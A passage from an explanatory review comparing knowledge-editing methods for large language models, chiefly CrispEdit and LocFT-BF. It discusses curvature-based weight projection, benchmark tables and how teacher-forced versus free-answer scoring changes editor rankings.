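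LocFT-BF also scales well. After 100,000 zsRE edits to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reliability was 99.8% and generalization 57.6%, while the average on general benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. However, the method requires revisiting all the facts during training. If edits arrive over time, Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest either fine-tuning again on the whole accumulated set or collecting new edits into small batches. Revisiting the facts makes the task easier than a test in which the model has to retain each edit without further training on it.

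### Protecting the rest of the model

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, also fine-tune on the desired answers, but they restrict the directions in which the weights can change. They use a sample of Wikipedia text to estimate how much a change would harm the model's existing abilities. For a small weight change Δ, the harm is approximately

½ ΔᵀGΔ,

where the matrix G describes how sharply the loss on that text curves in each direction. In some directions the harm grows quickly, and in many others it stays close to zero. CrispEdit computes the usual fine-tuning gradient, removes the parts that point in high-curvature directions and updates the weights with the rest. G is too large to store for a whole model, so CrispEdit approximates it layer by layer with pairs of much smaller matrices.

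AlphaEdit's projection is a stricter form of the same idea. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for the same layer and data, every change it allows also lies in a direction of zero curvature. CrispEdit can use these directions and others.

The main test made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used WILD's model judge, both with the usual instruction and with the bare question. CrispEdit-Seq makes the edits in groups of 100 without revisiting earlier ones, and Adam-NSCL is an older method that projects weight changes in a similar way to AlphaEdit. The table shows reliability on zsRE and, in the last column, accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K, in per cent:

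| Editor | Teacher forcing | Free, with instruction | Free, bare question | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.1 | 46.8 | 9.9 | 50.0 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.1 | 69.5 | 25.2 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 99.1 | 80.5 | 57.4 | 76.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 98.8 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 39.5 |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 98.3 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 74.0 |
| LoRA | 93.4 | 9.1 | 18.7 | 71.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.7 | 70.1 | 48.1 | 45.5 |
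| UltraEdit | 61.9 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 73.0 |

Plain fine-tuning is CrispEdit without the projection. Both have the same teacher-forced score, but CrispEdit scores 34 points higher in free answers with the instruction. The projection does not change the edit's prompts or prefixes, so the difference must come from protecting the rest of the model. GSM8K accuracy also supports this explanation, since it falls by almost a third after plain fine-tuning and not at all after CrispEdit.

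Reliability and GSM8K accuracy also recover together. When Ikram and colleagues estimated the curvature from 10 text samples, reliability was 54% and GSM8K accuracy was 58%. With 100 samples, the figures were 74% and 75%. General damage is therefore a major cause of failure after thousands of edits. Some tests don't detect this damage. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by only 0.2 points, but when the same model was asked about the status of the Cebu flowerpecker, a bird, it repeated the correct answer, "endangered species", over and over.

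Most of these editors score lower with the bare question. Overfitting to the prompt would have the opposite effect if the edits also used the bare question. Failure to stop generating is a more likely cause. If the teacher-forced score of 99.1% is a match ratio for the same prompt, at least 95% of answers with up to five tokens must begin with the complete gold answer. Most of the answers that the judge rejected would then have gone wrong after giving the gold answer.

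The same reasoning may explain why LocFT-BF scores 25% or 70% here but 99% in its own paper, with the same model, dataset and number of edits. Ikram and colleagues ran the other editors with EasyEdit's code and settings. They do not say whether the targets included an end token, as the targets did in the tests by Yang, Tang and colleagues. A missing end token would fit LocFT-BF's near-perfect teacher-forced score and poor free answers, but only running both versions under the same test could confirm this.

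CrispEdit's lead also depends partly on its settings. Ikram and colleagues used a different projection threshold for zsRE than for the other two datasets. With the other datasets' threshold, CrispEdit scores 71.2% on zsRE with the instruction, about the same as AlphaEdit's 70.1%. It still preserves maths ability much better than AlphaEdit. It also remains accurate after more edits, scoring 77% with the instruction after 10,000 edits, compared with 54% for LocFT-BF and 0.3% for AlphaEdit.

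### Whether the best editor remains the best

The editor with the highest teacher-forced score is often not the best at free answers. In the single-edit tests by Yang and colleagues, FT-M had the highest teacher-forced reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, tied with GRACE in two. It had the highest WILD reliability in only three, and MEND beat it by 28 points on zsRE with Mistral-7b.

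The ranking of the editors also changes in the CrispEdit tests. Of the eight editors in the table above, AlphaEdit ranks seventh with teacher forcing but third in free answers, with or without the instruction. Adam-NSCL ranks fourth with teacher forcing, but in free answers it ranks seventh with the instruction and last without it.

The prompt can also reverse a ranking based on free answers. On WikiBigEdit, a dataset of facts from Wikipedia, CrispEdit beats AlphaEdit 77% to 73% with the instruction but loses 28% to 74% with the bare question. Ikram and colleagues' claim that CrispEdit consistently has the best editing performance holds for this Llama model only with the instruction. On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, LocFT-BF beats CrispEdit on WikiBigEdit with either prompt.

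Some editor rankings stay the same when the scoring method changes. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gu and colleagues ranked AlphaEdit first, RLEdit second and UltraEdit third with all three of their scoring methods. After 1,000 sequential edits from QAEdit, FT-M was the best editor under both protocols on every model that Yang and colleagues tested, mainly because most of the other editors had collapsed.

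A very low teacher-forced score is still a good reason to reject an editor, because exact match at the gold length can't exceed the match ratio for the same prompt. For example, MEND scored zero on zsRE in both kinds of test that Ikram and colleagues ran. The teacher-forced score is much less useful for choosing among editors that all score close to 100%, as they do in most published comparisons of single edits.
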